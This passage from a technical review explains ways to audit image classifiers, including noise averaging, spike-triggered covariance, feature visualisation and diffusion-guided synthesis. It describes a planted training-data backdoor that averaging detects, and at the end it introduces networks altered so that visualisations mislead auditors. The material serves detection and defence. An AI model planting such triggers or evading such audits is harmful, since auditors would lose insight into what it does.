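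The proof pairs each image x with its reflection x* across the line that runs along w. Both images are equally likely and have the same weighted sum, so the unit responds equally to both. Adding them cancels the components perpendicular to w and leaves a multiple of w. This is true of every pair, so the whole average is also a multiple of w.

Noise that breaks the condition can give the wrong template. Take a classifier with two pixels that outputs "yes" when 2a + b is positive, so its template is (2, 1), and use noise in which each pixel is either 1 or −1. The classifier outputs "yes" for (1, 1) and (1, −1) and "no" for the other two images. The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference is (2, 0), as if the second pixel had no effect. This noise breaks the condition because it never contains (1.4, 0.2), the reflection of (1, 1) across the template. With Gaussian noise, the difference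 would be (1.43, 0.71), which is proportional to the template. The error is usually small when many pixels carry similar weight, but Gaussian noise avoids it altogether.

Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, add two qualifications. Averaging works only if the non-linear step makes the average of the images that excite the unit differ from the average of all the images, so it fails if the step is squaring, for example. And if the response depends on several weighted sums, as it normally does in the deeper layers of a network, the average is a blend of their templates and may not match any of them.

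Each unit in the first layer computes a single weighted sum, so an auditor can check the method's results there against the actual weights. Borji and Lin averaged a million random patterns for units in two small convolutional networks and recovered the first-layer kernels that training had produced. Because some units never responded, they had to replace the usual non-linear step in one network with a smoother one (tanh). An auditor who cannot retrain a network may find that some units stay inactive on noise and so have no average.

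### Templates from small networks

Borji and Lin's main experiment used a small convolutional network that was 99.2% accurate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They fed it a million 28×28-pixel noise images. The average images for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. The network classified most of the noise images as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares many strokes with other digits.

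To find out how much information the averages contained, the researchers used them as templates in a crude classifier. They multiplied each test image by each template, pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the class with the highest total. They did the same with other templates and with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on either dataset.

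| Template | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages from the convolutional network, white noise | 25.8% | 23.7% |
| Averages from the convolutional network, structured noise | 35.5% | 21.7% |
| Averages from logistic regression, white noise | 47.6% | – |
| Mean training image of each class | 63.1% | 28.7% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% | – |

The templates contain information about the classes, but they describe only a small part of what a network with 99.2% accuracy computes. Recognisable templates are also not necessarily better classifiers. Logistic regression, which scores each class with a single weighted sum of the pixels, produced averages that did not look like digits, yet they classified digits almost twice as well as the convolutional network's recognisable ones. The appearance of the templates is weak evidence for Borji and Lin's suggestion that convolutional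 networks may extract features in the same way as human vision.

On CIFAR-10, the network's averages did not resemble the objects. Borji and Lin attribute this to photographed objects not being centred and aligned as digits are. If a network recognises a bird anywhere in the image, different noise images will contain bird-like patterns in different places, and averaging will blur them together. A simulation in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) illustrates how poorly a single fixed template can fit an object that shifts or changes size. The template's average match with shifted or resized versions of a shape was 0.27, where 1 is perfect. Taking the best match among 45 shifted and resized templates raised the average to 0.72.

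Borji and Lin also added the templates to real digits to see whether this changed the network's answers. The network assigned images that were 80% template and 20% digit to the template's class 21% of the time, compared with 10% for digits without a template. When they used the mean training digit instead of the template, the rate was 99%. The templates affect the network's answers, but much less than the mean digits do.

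The most useful result for an audit comes from networks with a planted flaw. Borji and Lin put a small cross in the top left corner of half of the 0s in the training set and labelled those images "1". The trained network did very well on clean digits but misclassified every 0 that had the cross. Its classification images resembled those of the normal network, except for a strong spot where the cross had been. Similar tests with marked 8s, and with marked birds in CIFAR-10, also revealed where the mark was. Each mark was always in the same place, which is the easiest case for averaging. Borji and Lin judged the results by eye and did not measure how often such spots would appear in a normal network.

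### What happens with large networks

Borji and Lin repeated the classification test on seven ImageNet networks, using a million noise images for each network and 50,000 real photographs from 1,000 classes. The table shows five of the networks.

| Network | Accuracy of the templates (chance: 0.1%) | Classes that received no noise image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.180% | 564 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.152% | 539 |
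| DenseNet-201 | 0.118% | 998 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.102% | 999 |
| VGG-19 | 0.074% | 994 |

The best result amounts to 90 photographs classified correctly, compared with about 50 by guessing. GoogLeNet gave the same answer for all one million noise images, so there was nothing to compare.

The test put the networks at a disadvantage because they were trained on 224×224-pixel images, while the noise images were only 32×32 and had structure derived from CIFAR-10. Borji and Lin expect better results from full-sized noise and more samples.

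A calculation shows how far more samples could help. If a classifier uses a single weighted sum of d pixel values and splits N Gaussian noise images evenly between two answers, the correlation between the classification image and the true template is about

1 / √(1 + πd / 2N)

For a digit of 784 pixels and 10,000 noise images, this gives 0.94. That fits Borji and Lin's observation that the MNIST averages began to look like digits at about 10,000 images. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a million noise images would still give 0.90. But if the classifier gives the answer for only one noise image in a thousand, a million images would give 0.26, and reaching 0.90 would take about 57 million.

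That is a lot of computing, but it is possible. The greater difficulty is that the network does not assign noise images evenly across the classes, and a class that receives none has no average, however many images the auditor adds. This also happens in small networks. In *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2026), the network assigned every noise image to one of three CIFAR-10 classes, and its internal representations of the noise images formed a cluster separate from all the classes. Its training set had included noise images, so it may not be typical.

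If the network assigns no noise images to a class, an auditor who can read the class scores can still compute a template by averaging all the noise images, each weighted by its score for that class, as in spike-triggered averaging. This works because the score varies between images even when another class always scores higher. However, the template describes how the network responds to noise, and a deep network may respond to different patterns in photographs.

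### Reducing the number of images

Adding structure to the noise can make each image more informative. Borji and Lin first described the MNIST training images as sums of small striped patches called Gabor wavelets, then generated noise from similar combinations of patches. This raised the templates' accuracy on MNIST from 25.8% to 35.5% but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10. They also generated noise with a briefly trained autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. About 100 of these images were enough to produce recognisable digits.

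The structure in the average may come from the noise rather than the classifier. If the noise images already contain faint digits, the average of those labelled "3" will look like a 3 for almost any accurate classifier. Roop and colleagues make the same objection to human studies that add noise to a known example. One safeguard is to generate the noise without using images from the training set. Another is to repeat the analysis with a second classifier known to work differently and check that the template changes.

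Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*. They started from a face midway between the average male and average female face and added 20,000 noise patterns to it, one at a time, each built from 4,092 striped components. VGG-Face, a network first trained to identify people, labelled 11,736 of the resulting faces male and 8,264 female. Its classification image correlated at 0.73 with one from 16 human observers. The classification image from AlexNet, which was first trained on everyday objects, correlated at −0.04 with the human one, although AlexNet classified 89.3% of real faces correctly.

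The method may have failed to recover what AlexNet used, although the researchers conclude that AlexNet used completely different information. In a follow-up test, they applied each classification image as a template to 26,902 real faces and measured the gap between the totals for men and women in standard deviations. The gap was 1.62 for VGG-Face's template, 1.58 for the human one, and −0.35 for AlexNet's, which is small and in the wrong direction. A template that sorts faces the wrong way cannot explain how AlexNet classified most of them correctly.

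Compressive sensing reduces the number of images needed without adding structure to the noise. It assumes that the template consists of a few simple components, such as cosine waves of different frequencies. Roop and colleagues compute the usual difference between the two groups for each component, then rebuild the template from only the largest differences. In simulations and in existing data from human observers, this gave better templates from fewer trials. They report that an earlier method based on the same assumption needed about 80% fewer trials. Neither result comes from an image network, whose template may contain fine detail that a few waves cannot represent.

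For very simple networks, it is possible to do without noise images entirely. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive a formula for the best linear approximation to a network with one hidden layer, given Gaussian inputs. The coefficients are

β = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x))

where f(x) is the network's output. For white noise, the first factor only changes the scale, so β is what spike-triggered averaging would converge to with unlimited images. For noise whose pixels are correlated, it corrects for the correlation.

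Belrose and Rigg applied the formula to an MNIST network, using inputs with the same averages and covariances as the real digits. They then removed the main directions of the linear approximation from the test images. The network's accuracy was below 50% after they removed four directions and close to chance after they removed all ten, although people could still read the digits. The approximation had therefore captured patterns that the network needed to classify real images. This drop in accuracy is much stronger evidence than a template that merely looks right, but the formula covers only networks with a single hidden layer.

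### A unit that averaging misses

Some units respond equally to a pattern and its negative, such as a unit that detects an edge regardless of which side is brighter. A network can build such an edge detector by adding the outputs of two units that detect edges of opposite contrast.

Take a unit that computes (a − b)² from two pixels, and again let each pixel be 1 or −1:

| Image (a, b) | Response | Response × image |
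|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 4 | (4, −4) |
| (−1, 1) | 4 | (−4, 4) |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The last column adds up to (0, 0), so the spike-triggered average is blank even though the unit is highly selective. Using more images or Gaussian noise would not help, because every image would still be as likely as its negative.

The relationship between the pixels still reveals the pattern. In both images that excite the unit, a and b have opposite signs, so their product is −1, whereas over all four images it averages zero. Spike-triggered covariance extends this comparison to every pair of pixels to find directions in which the images that excite a unit vary more, or less, than the noise as a whole.

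*Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* compares averaging with the covariance method in a simulation with 120,000 samples. For a unit that applied a simple non-linear step to a weighted sum, the average had a correlation of 0.990 with the true template. The correlation was 0.061 for a unit that squared the sum, but the covariance method recovered that unit's template with a correlation of 0.989.

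Schwartz and colleagues note that covariance requires Gaussian noise, not merely radially symmetric noise. It is also harder to use on large images because it needs an entry for every pair of pixel values, which is about 300,000 entries for an MNIST digit and more than 11 billion for a 224×224 colour image. An auditor can reduce this number by examining a unit in an early layer, which responds to only a small patch. A blank average should count as "no linear template found", not as evidence that the unit ignores the image.

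### The response to an average image

A network's response to an average image can differ from its average response to the images in the group, so feeding the average image back into the network may not show what a typical member does. The unit in the last example has an average response of 4 to the images (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but its response to their average, (0, 0), is 0.

When Borji and Lin fed the MNIST templates back into the network, it classified all of them correctly except the one for "8", which it labelled "2", even though it had labelled every noise image in that average "8". An auditor who wants to know how a network typically responds to a group of images should run each image separately and average the responses, as with mean feature maps.

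### Averages of real photographs

Averaging can also reveal flaws in the training data without using a network. The average of all the photographs in a class shows what they share at fixed locations, such as a bright upper half, a green background or a label in one corner. On CIFAR-10, the class means alone classified 28.7% of the test images correctly, almost three times the chance rate, so position and colour partly predict the class.

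Borji and Lin's planted cross would also be visible this way. If the digits are about equally common, half of the 0s make up about a third of the images labelled "1", so the cross should appear in the mean "1" at about a third of full brightness. Classification images are more useful when the auditor has the network but not its training data.

Small differences between class means can arise by chance. If each of two classes has 1,000 images and a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 60 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the standard error of the difference is 60 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 2.7. A difference of two or three levels at one pixel could therefore easily be chance, but a difference of ten across a whole corner is worth investigating.

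Class means can't rule out bias, because averaging removes fine detail and cues whose position varies between images. In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), networks learned to tell with high accuracy which of several web collections a photograph came from. Controlled experiments traced this accuracy to low-level signs of image resolution rather than to what the photographs showed, and a mean image is too blurred to preserve such signs. A visible difference between class means shows only that a cue is available, so the auditor still has to test whether the network uses it.

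### The mean ImageNet image and banded weights

The average of all ImageNet photographs looks almost uniform in ordinary colours. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged its three colour channels and displayed the result as a heat map, which revealed a difference in brightness between the top and the bottom. They connected this difference to the horizontal bands that Petrov and colleagues had described in the kernels of a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer.

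Petrov and colleagues had traced the bands to global average pooling, the step in which a network replaces each final feature map with its average. Pooling discards position, so the last convolution is the last layer that can use it. A column of three positions shows how bands could help preserve information about height. Suppose a feature has the value 1 at the top and 0 elsewhere, and a kernel three rows high has weights of 2, 1 and 0 from top to bottom. With zero padding, the outputs are 1, 2 and 0, which sum to 3. If the feature is at the bottom instead, the outputs are 0, 0 and 1, which sum to 1, so the pooled value depends on the feature's height. If all three weights were 1, both sums would be 2.

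Alsallakh and colleagues say that the resemblance between the bands and the mean image confirms the role of the training data. Resemblance alone is not enough to confirm this, because photographs differ between top and bottom in many ways, and average brightness may not be what causes the bands. A better test is to train the same network on photographs rotated by 90° and see whether the bands rotate too. If they do, the vertical arrangement of the photographs is responsible, though perhaps not their brightness.

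### Averaging activations

An auditor can also average a layer's activations instead of pixels. Borji and Lin averaged the activations of a CIFAR-10 network's sixth convolutional layer over the noise images labelled "car". When they added this average to the layer's activations for a photograph of a frog, the network classified the photograph as a car. Some classes were easier to induce than others. Because the edit changed the classification, it is better evidence that the later layers use the pattern than a picture of the average would be.

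An activation atlas uses averages to map what a whole layer responds to. Its maker runs a large collection of photographs through the network and records the layer's activations at one position in each. An algorithm then arranges these activations on a flat map so that similar ones are close together. The maker divides the map into a grid, averages the activations in each cell, and uses feature visualisation to turn each average into a picture. An auditor can look through the map for unexpected neighbours, such as a class surrounded by pictures of its usual background.

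Averaging only similar activations reduces but does not eliminate the blending that spoils averages of whole classes. If half of the activations in a cell are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), a combination that none of the photographs produced. Before treating a strange picture in an atlas as a flaw, an auditor should look at the photographs in that cell and check whether their activations resemble the average.

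## Synthesising images that excite a chosen unit

Averaging relies on noise images that excite a unit by chance. Feature visualisation instead starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The resulting image can contain shapes and colours that come from the method rather than the network, so an auditor needs to know what each step contributes.

### The basic procedure

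1. Choose a unit and a single number r(x) that measures its response to an image x. For a channel, this can be the average of its feature map.
2. Fill the image with random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient, which is the rate at which r(x) would change with each pixel value.
4. Change every pixel in proportion to its gradient.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 hundreds or thousands of times.

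Step 4 is

x ← x + η ∂r/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. The network's weights stay fixed. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, this finds only a local maximum, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

Larger pixel values often produce larger activations, so the search also needs a limit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised

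S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S(x) is the score of the chosen class and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large pixel values.

For the earlier two-pixel classifier, whose score is 2a + b, setting λ to 0.5 gives the gradient (2 − a, 1 − b). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the image becomes (0.2, 0.1), then (0.38, 0.19), and eventually settles at (2, 1), which is the template.

The procedure also works on (a − b)², the unit that averaging missed. Starting from (0.1, 0), the gradient is (0.2, −0.2), so a becomes brighter and b darker. Starting from (0, 0.1), the signs reverse and the search ends with the opposite pattern. One run therefore shows only one of the two patterns that excite the unit. At (0, 0), the gradient is zero and the image never changes, which is one reason to start from noise.

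For a class, the score before the softmax is usually a better target than the probability. If two classes score 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Lowering the second score to −2 raises this to 98% without changing the first score. An image that maximises the probability may therefore mostly show what suppresses the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues tried both and got clearer pictures from the scores.

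### What each restraint adds to the picture

Without further constraints, the image usually fills with fine, noise-like patterns that excite the unit but do not occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) attributes these partly to strided layers, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient as well as in feature maps.

A smoothness penalty subtracts the total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, from the objective. The rows 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 1 1 have the same penalty on pixel size, but their total variations are 3 and 1, so the search favours the second. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges.

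Another restraint is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that excite the unit in many alignments keep growing. Take a unit with weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 on four neighbouring pixels. A repeating pattern of 1, −1, 1, −1 gives a response of 4, but after a shift of one pixel it gives −4, so the average is 0. For a unit with weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1, the matching pattern gives 4 before the shift and 0 after it, so the average is 2 and this coarser pattern keeps growing.

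Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for each image. At every step they added a 16-pixel border, shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5°, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the border off. The border is meant to avoid edge artefacts, so an auditor looking for padding artefacts should leave it out.

The search can also adjust the strengths of waves of different frequencies instead of individual pixels. Suppose an image has two pixels, m + 0.1d and m − 0.1d, where m controls their brightness and d their contrast. The gradient for d contains a factor of 0.1, and any change in d is multiplied by 0.1 again when it reaches the pixels. If the unit is equally sensitive to both, contrast therefore grows 100 times more slowly than brightness. Fine detail can still appear, but only if the gradient consistently points towards it. Olah and colleagues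 were unsure whether adjusting waves only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends.

Some recent methods copy the statistics of photographs more closely. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO, a response to older methods that relied on many tricks and worked poorly on deep networks. MACO fixes the strength of each frequency and changes only the phase, which is how the waves line up. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead matches the distribution of the image's internal features to a reference distribution, which reduces repetitive patterns.

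The strongest restraint is an image generator, a network that turns a short code into a realistic image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, adjusted the code y to maximise

r(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where G(y) is the generated image. Their generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the features of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The pictures were best for CaffeNet itself and tended to get worse for networks with less similar designs, so a poor picture may reflect a mismatch with the generator rather than a vague feature. A good picture is not strong evidence either. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was.

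| Restraint | What it removes | What it can add or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Size penalty | Extreme pixel values | Lowers contrast |
| Smoothness | Pixel-level noise | Adds blur and hides a response to fine texture |
| Random shifts, rotations and scaling | Patterns that work in only one alignment | Hides a preference for an exact position, angle or size |
| Frequency-space parameters | Fast-growing fine detail | Adds the colours and the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs |
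| Image generator | Anything the generator cannot draw | Adds whole objects and backgrounds |

Olah and colleagues describe a trade-off in how strongly to restrain the images. Weak restraints keep out misleading correlations but produce images less connected to the network's normal use. Strong restraints produce realistic images that may contain things the unit does not respond to. An auditor can therefore synthesise images for the same unit under several restraints. The unit probably responds to any feature that appears under all of them.

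### Dumbbells with arms and lawn mowers on grass

The best-known finding comes from *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They synthesised images for the class "dumbbell", and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The constraint they describe only made the image's statistics resemble those of photographs, for instance by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, so it is unlikely to have produced the arms. They suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

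The post reports no test of this explanation, so the bias remains unconfirmed. The images suggest that arms raise the dumbbell score, but the network might still recognise a dumbbell on a rack. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells without arms, and of arms without dumbbells, would show whether the association causes errors.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar case when their synthesised image for "lawn mower" contained grass. They argue that a photograph of a mower on grass cannot show which of the two excites the neuron, whereas grass in a synthesised image makes it more likely that the neuron responds to grass. But the generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, and if mowers usually stand on grass in those photographs, it may draw grass whenever it draws a mower. To confirm the bias, the auditor would need to change the grass and see whether the score changes.

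### Synthesis guided by diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time, often guided by a text prompt. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses one such model, Stable Diffusion, to investigate classifiers. Its sampling method always produces the same image from the same starting noise and prompt, so DiG-IN can trace the gradient of a classifier's output back through all the denoising steps. It then adjusts the starting noise and the numerical form of the prompt, leaving the classifier and the diffusion model unchanged.

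One use is to find images on which two classifiers disagree. The method maximises

p₁(c | x) − p₂(c | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class c. The search starts from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. In the main experiment, the first classifier was a version of CLIP that compares an image with the text of each class name, and the second was a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. To check the errors they found, Augustin and colleagues searched a large web collection for similar real photographs. The table gives the two classifiers' confidence for two real photographs per class.

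| Class | What the photographs show | CLIP | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles | 100%, 100% | 18%, 2% |
| Steel arch bridge | Arch bridges not made of steel | 98%, 99% | 0%, 0% |
| Wooden spoon | Spoons on wooden tables | 94%, 99% | 0%, 7% |
| Space bar | Bars with a space theme | 81%, 40% | 0%, 0% |

These errors therefore also occur on real photographs. The photographs do not show how common the errors are, because the search tool itself used CLIP and may have favoured images that CLIP misreads. There is better evidence for bridges, since CLIP labelled 14% of the viaduct photographs in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges.

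Another comparison used two vision transformers, one trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to images. When the method raised the robust network's confidence and lowered the other's, the objects kept their shapes but became smooth, like cartoons. This agrees with earlier findings that such training makes networks rely more on shape.

DiG-IN can also edit a real photograph x₀ to raise or lower one unit. In simplified form, it maximises

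±r(x) − w‖M ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²

where M is 1 on the object and 0 on the background, and w sets how strongly the method protects the object. The plus sign raises the unit and the minus sign lowers it. Augustin and colleagues applied this to units that earlier researchers had labelled as spurious.

For the class "fiddler crab", raising one such unit added sand and lowering it removed the sand. Across six photographs, lowering the unit reduced the network's confidence from at least 86% to at most 34%. Changing a unit for "prairie chicken" similarly added or removed dry grass. In one photograph, confidence was 87% before editing, 97% with more grass and 1% with the grass removed.

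The effect was not always so strong. Lowering the activation of a unit for "gondola" left confidence at 87% or higher in five of six photographs, so the unit may have little effect on the answer. Raising the activation of a unit for "American alligator" reduced confidence in two of six photographs, once from 60% to 7%. A unit can therefore respond to a cue that doesn't always raise confidence in the class.

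The crab and prairie-chicken edits are much better evidence that a network relies on a cue than the dumbbell images, because they change the background while largely preserving the animal. However, an edit can change more than the intended cue. Testing on unedited photographs of crabs away from sand would show how often the bias causes errors.

### Realism and the generator's own content

Realistic images are easier to interpret and closer to what the network normally handles. An earlier method that changed pixels directly raised the activation of the fiddler-crab unit to about 10, but the images showed mostly artificial patterns, and the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" was zero. DiG-IN's strongest edit raised the activation only to 5.74, but the network's confidence was 99%. In a user study of edits that turned one class into another, participants rated DiG-IN's images as realistic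 76.0% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an older diffusion method.

The generator can also mislead. When Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a Welsh springer spaniel into a Clumber spaniel, the prompt produced a person because Stable Diffusion did not associate "Clumber" with a dog. They also warn that the method may miss flaws involving things Stable Diffusion cannot draw.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, generated images for one feature of DINOv3 while also making the images match a fixed text prompt more closely. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the images' content changed considerably. Images with very different content can therefore excite a feature about equally, and a prompt can determine which of them the auditor sees.

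Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses no text prompt. It adds the gradient of the feature's activation to each denoising step and aims to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βr(x))

where p(x) is the probability of image x under the diffusion model and β sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose 1% of images give an activation of 5, the rest give 0, and β is 1. The weight of the first group is 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48 and that of the second is 0.99, so the first group makes up 60% of the samples. If only one image in a million gave an activation of 5, that group would make up about one sample in 6,700, and an auditor would probably never see it. This matches a limitation that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the method may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural ones that matter to the network.

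They tested the method on 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction in the layer and tends to have a more consistent meaning than a single neuron. Four people and two language models looked at four images per feature and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images showed a shared concept. The raters were not told which method had produced the images.

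| Method | What it adjusts | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | Alignment of waves | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | Text prompt of a diffusion model | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | Denoising steps of a diffusion model | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All three methods reached similar activations, so weaker activation does not explain the difference in scores. But the scores measure whether raters saw a clear concept, not whether it was the right one, which favours a generator that produces coherent objects.

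As a simple control, the auditor can compare the image before and after optimisation, using the same starting noise and prompt. Anything already present before optimisation may come from the generator. The auditor can then lower the unit's activation and check whether the suspected cue disappears.

### Why one preferred image is not enough

A single synthesised image shows only one thing that excites a unit, so a description based on it can be too narrow. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then synthesised several images together and added a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur. Photographs that excited the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. However, rewarding differences can introduce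 unrelated details.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2026), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, study the range of images a unit tolerates with a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. They start from a reference image x₀ that strongly excites the unit and measure two quantities for each new image x:

D = ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ and R = |r(x) − r(x₀)|

where f is either the image itself or the activity of an earlier layer. To find changes that the unit tolerates, the method makes D large and keeps R small. To find small changes that destroy the response, it makes R large and keeps D small.

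The two goals conflict, so the method keeps every image that no other candidate beats on both. Suppose three candidates for a tolerated change have (D, R) values of (200, 10), (250, 30) and (180, 20). The method discards the third because the first has a larger D and a smaller R. It keeps the other two because the second has a larger D than the first but also a larger R.

An evolutionary algorithm generates a set of codes, each with 4,096 numbers, and an image generator turns them into images. The algorithm then uses the network's responses to these images to generate better codes. Because this search needs no gradients, it also works when the auditor can only measure responses, as in experiments with biological neurons.

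Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 class outputs of a ResNet-50 trained to withstand misleading changes. They measured D in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of image | Average distance from the reference | Average fall in response |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated change | 271 | 34% |
| Destructive change | 72 | 111% |

An image in this experiment has 150,528 values, so the greatest possible distance is 388. The destructive changes are equivalent to changing every value by about 0.19. They were large enough to see easily, partly because the network was robust and partly because the search was designed to silence the unit completely. The tolerated changes are equivalent to changing every value by about 0.70. They reduced the response, but rotating, shifting or resizing the reference image could reduce it more while changing the pixels less.

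The results depended on the layer in which the method measured D. When it used pixels, the tolerated images differed mostly in brightness and contrast. With a middle layer they differed in texture and colour, and with a late layer they differed in ways such as viewpoint or the number of copies of the object. An auditor who measures D in only one layer will miss some of what the unit ignores.

In a further experiment in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, 25 people sorted the tolerated images into 12 categories. They recognised images from the robust network more often than images from an ordinary ResNet-50. The advantage was largest for images made by changing pixels and shrank for later layers. The tolerated images showed differences that were not apparent from the preferred images. On preferred images alone, the robust network seemed closely aligned with human vision, since people recognised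 them about as well as photographs.

### Choosing units and the number of images

A network may have thousands of units, so an auditor usually has to select some. An auditor can start with the class scores, because they directly determine the answer, and then consider units in the layer just before them. Each of these units contributes to a class score by its activation times its weight for that class. The most active unit does not always contribute the most, since a unit with an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.6, while one with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.8 contributes 1.6.

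A single neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as one shown by Olah and colleagues that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Features from a sparse autoencoder may be easier to interpret, and the older methods also work on them. *SALVE* (2025), for example, synthesises images for such features using a size penalty, a smoothness penalty and random transformations. Whether auditors study neurons or features, it is better to select them before looking at the pictures, or to include a random sample. Otherwise the most striking pictures may mislead readers about how well the method works.

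An auditor who synthesises more images is less likely to miss a pattern that excites the unit. Suppose a unit responds to two patterns and each independent run has a 20% chance of producing the rarer one. The chance of missing it is 41% (0.8⁴) with four images, the number Zhou and colleagues used, and 11% with ten, the number Tausani and colleagues used for each type of change. Several images from the same optimised prompt reduce this chance less than independent runs do, because the prompt has already fixed part of their content.

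### Labels and how they go wrong

Once the images exist, someone has to describe what they have in common. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for whole classes. It searches for words that, as a Stable Diffusion prompt, produce images that strongly activate the classifier. A language model captions 50 of these images, and another instance of the model uses the captions to write a report on the classifier's possible biases. Finding the prompt takes about ten minutes per class.

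The search for words was most useful for classes that depend on context. Carnemolla and colleagues compared 15 ImageNet classes associated with spurious features with 15 associated with features of the object itself. Compared with the class name alone, optimised prompts raised the activation score from 43 to 63 for the first group and from 86 to 88 for the second. Results varied so much between classes that the first group's 20-point gain may be partly chance.

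A unit's label can be too broad as well as too narrow. To synthesise images for a unit, DiG-IN starts with a list of objects that a language model identifies in the unit's five most strongly activating training photographs. For two units in one ImageNet classifier, the best word was "water". Two images generated from that prompt gave one of the units activations of 0.02 and 2.12, compared with 7.95 and 7.24 for strongly activating training photographs. Optimisation raised the activations for the generated images to 17.61 and 16.42. The unit responded to a particular appearance of water, and images optimised for three other "water" units barely excited it. The high activations after optimisation need cautious interpretation because they far exceed any from the training photographs.

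Some features have no short verbal description, so a label may leave out something important. A language model can also invent a cue, or describe something the generator added. To check for invented cues, Carnemolla and colleagues added the main cue from each report to the image prompt, and the classifier's activation increased. They also started some searches from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the method still found features of the correct class. Both checks used generated images, so they cannot rule out a bias shared by the generator and the classifier.

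Such checks are still needed when people replace language models. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, people and both language models gave EnergyDPS the highest scores, but Gemini rated MACO well above DiffExplainer while people rated the two about equally. Raters may also agree on an incorrect description because they all notice the same irrelevant object.

A better test is whether the label predicts the unit's response to new images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies this test to neurons in the visual system of monkeys. It captions in detail the images that excite a neuron most and least, then has a language model compare the captions and propose a description, because language models compare text more reliably than sets of images. It then generates new images from that description and tests them on a network that predicts the neuron's responses. These images strongly activated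 many more neurons than random ImageNet photographs did.

Without the comparison with random photographs, a description might appear to work only because the neuron responds to almost anything. The test still relies on a model of each neuron, and the original images came from ImageNet, so the model and the descriptions may share biases. An auditor of an image network can measure the unit directly. The most useful test set would contain photographs from a different source, some that match the label and others that are similar but lack the described feature.

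## Checking that artificial images are processed like natural ones

An artificial image can activate parts of a network that photographs never activate, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how it processes photographs. Suppose a unit computes a + 5 × max(0, b − 10) from two features, a and b, and no photograph raises b above 10. On photographs, the unit responds only to a. An artificial image with a = 2 and b = 20 produces a response of 52, of which 50 comes from b. An auditor who saw only that image would describe the unit as mainly a detector of b, although b never affects its response to photographs.

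### Networks altered to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered trained ImageNet classifiers so that feature visualisation produced pictures unrelated to a unit's behaviour on photographs.

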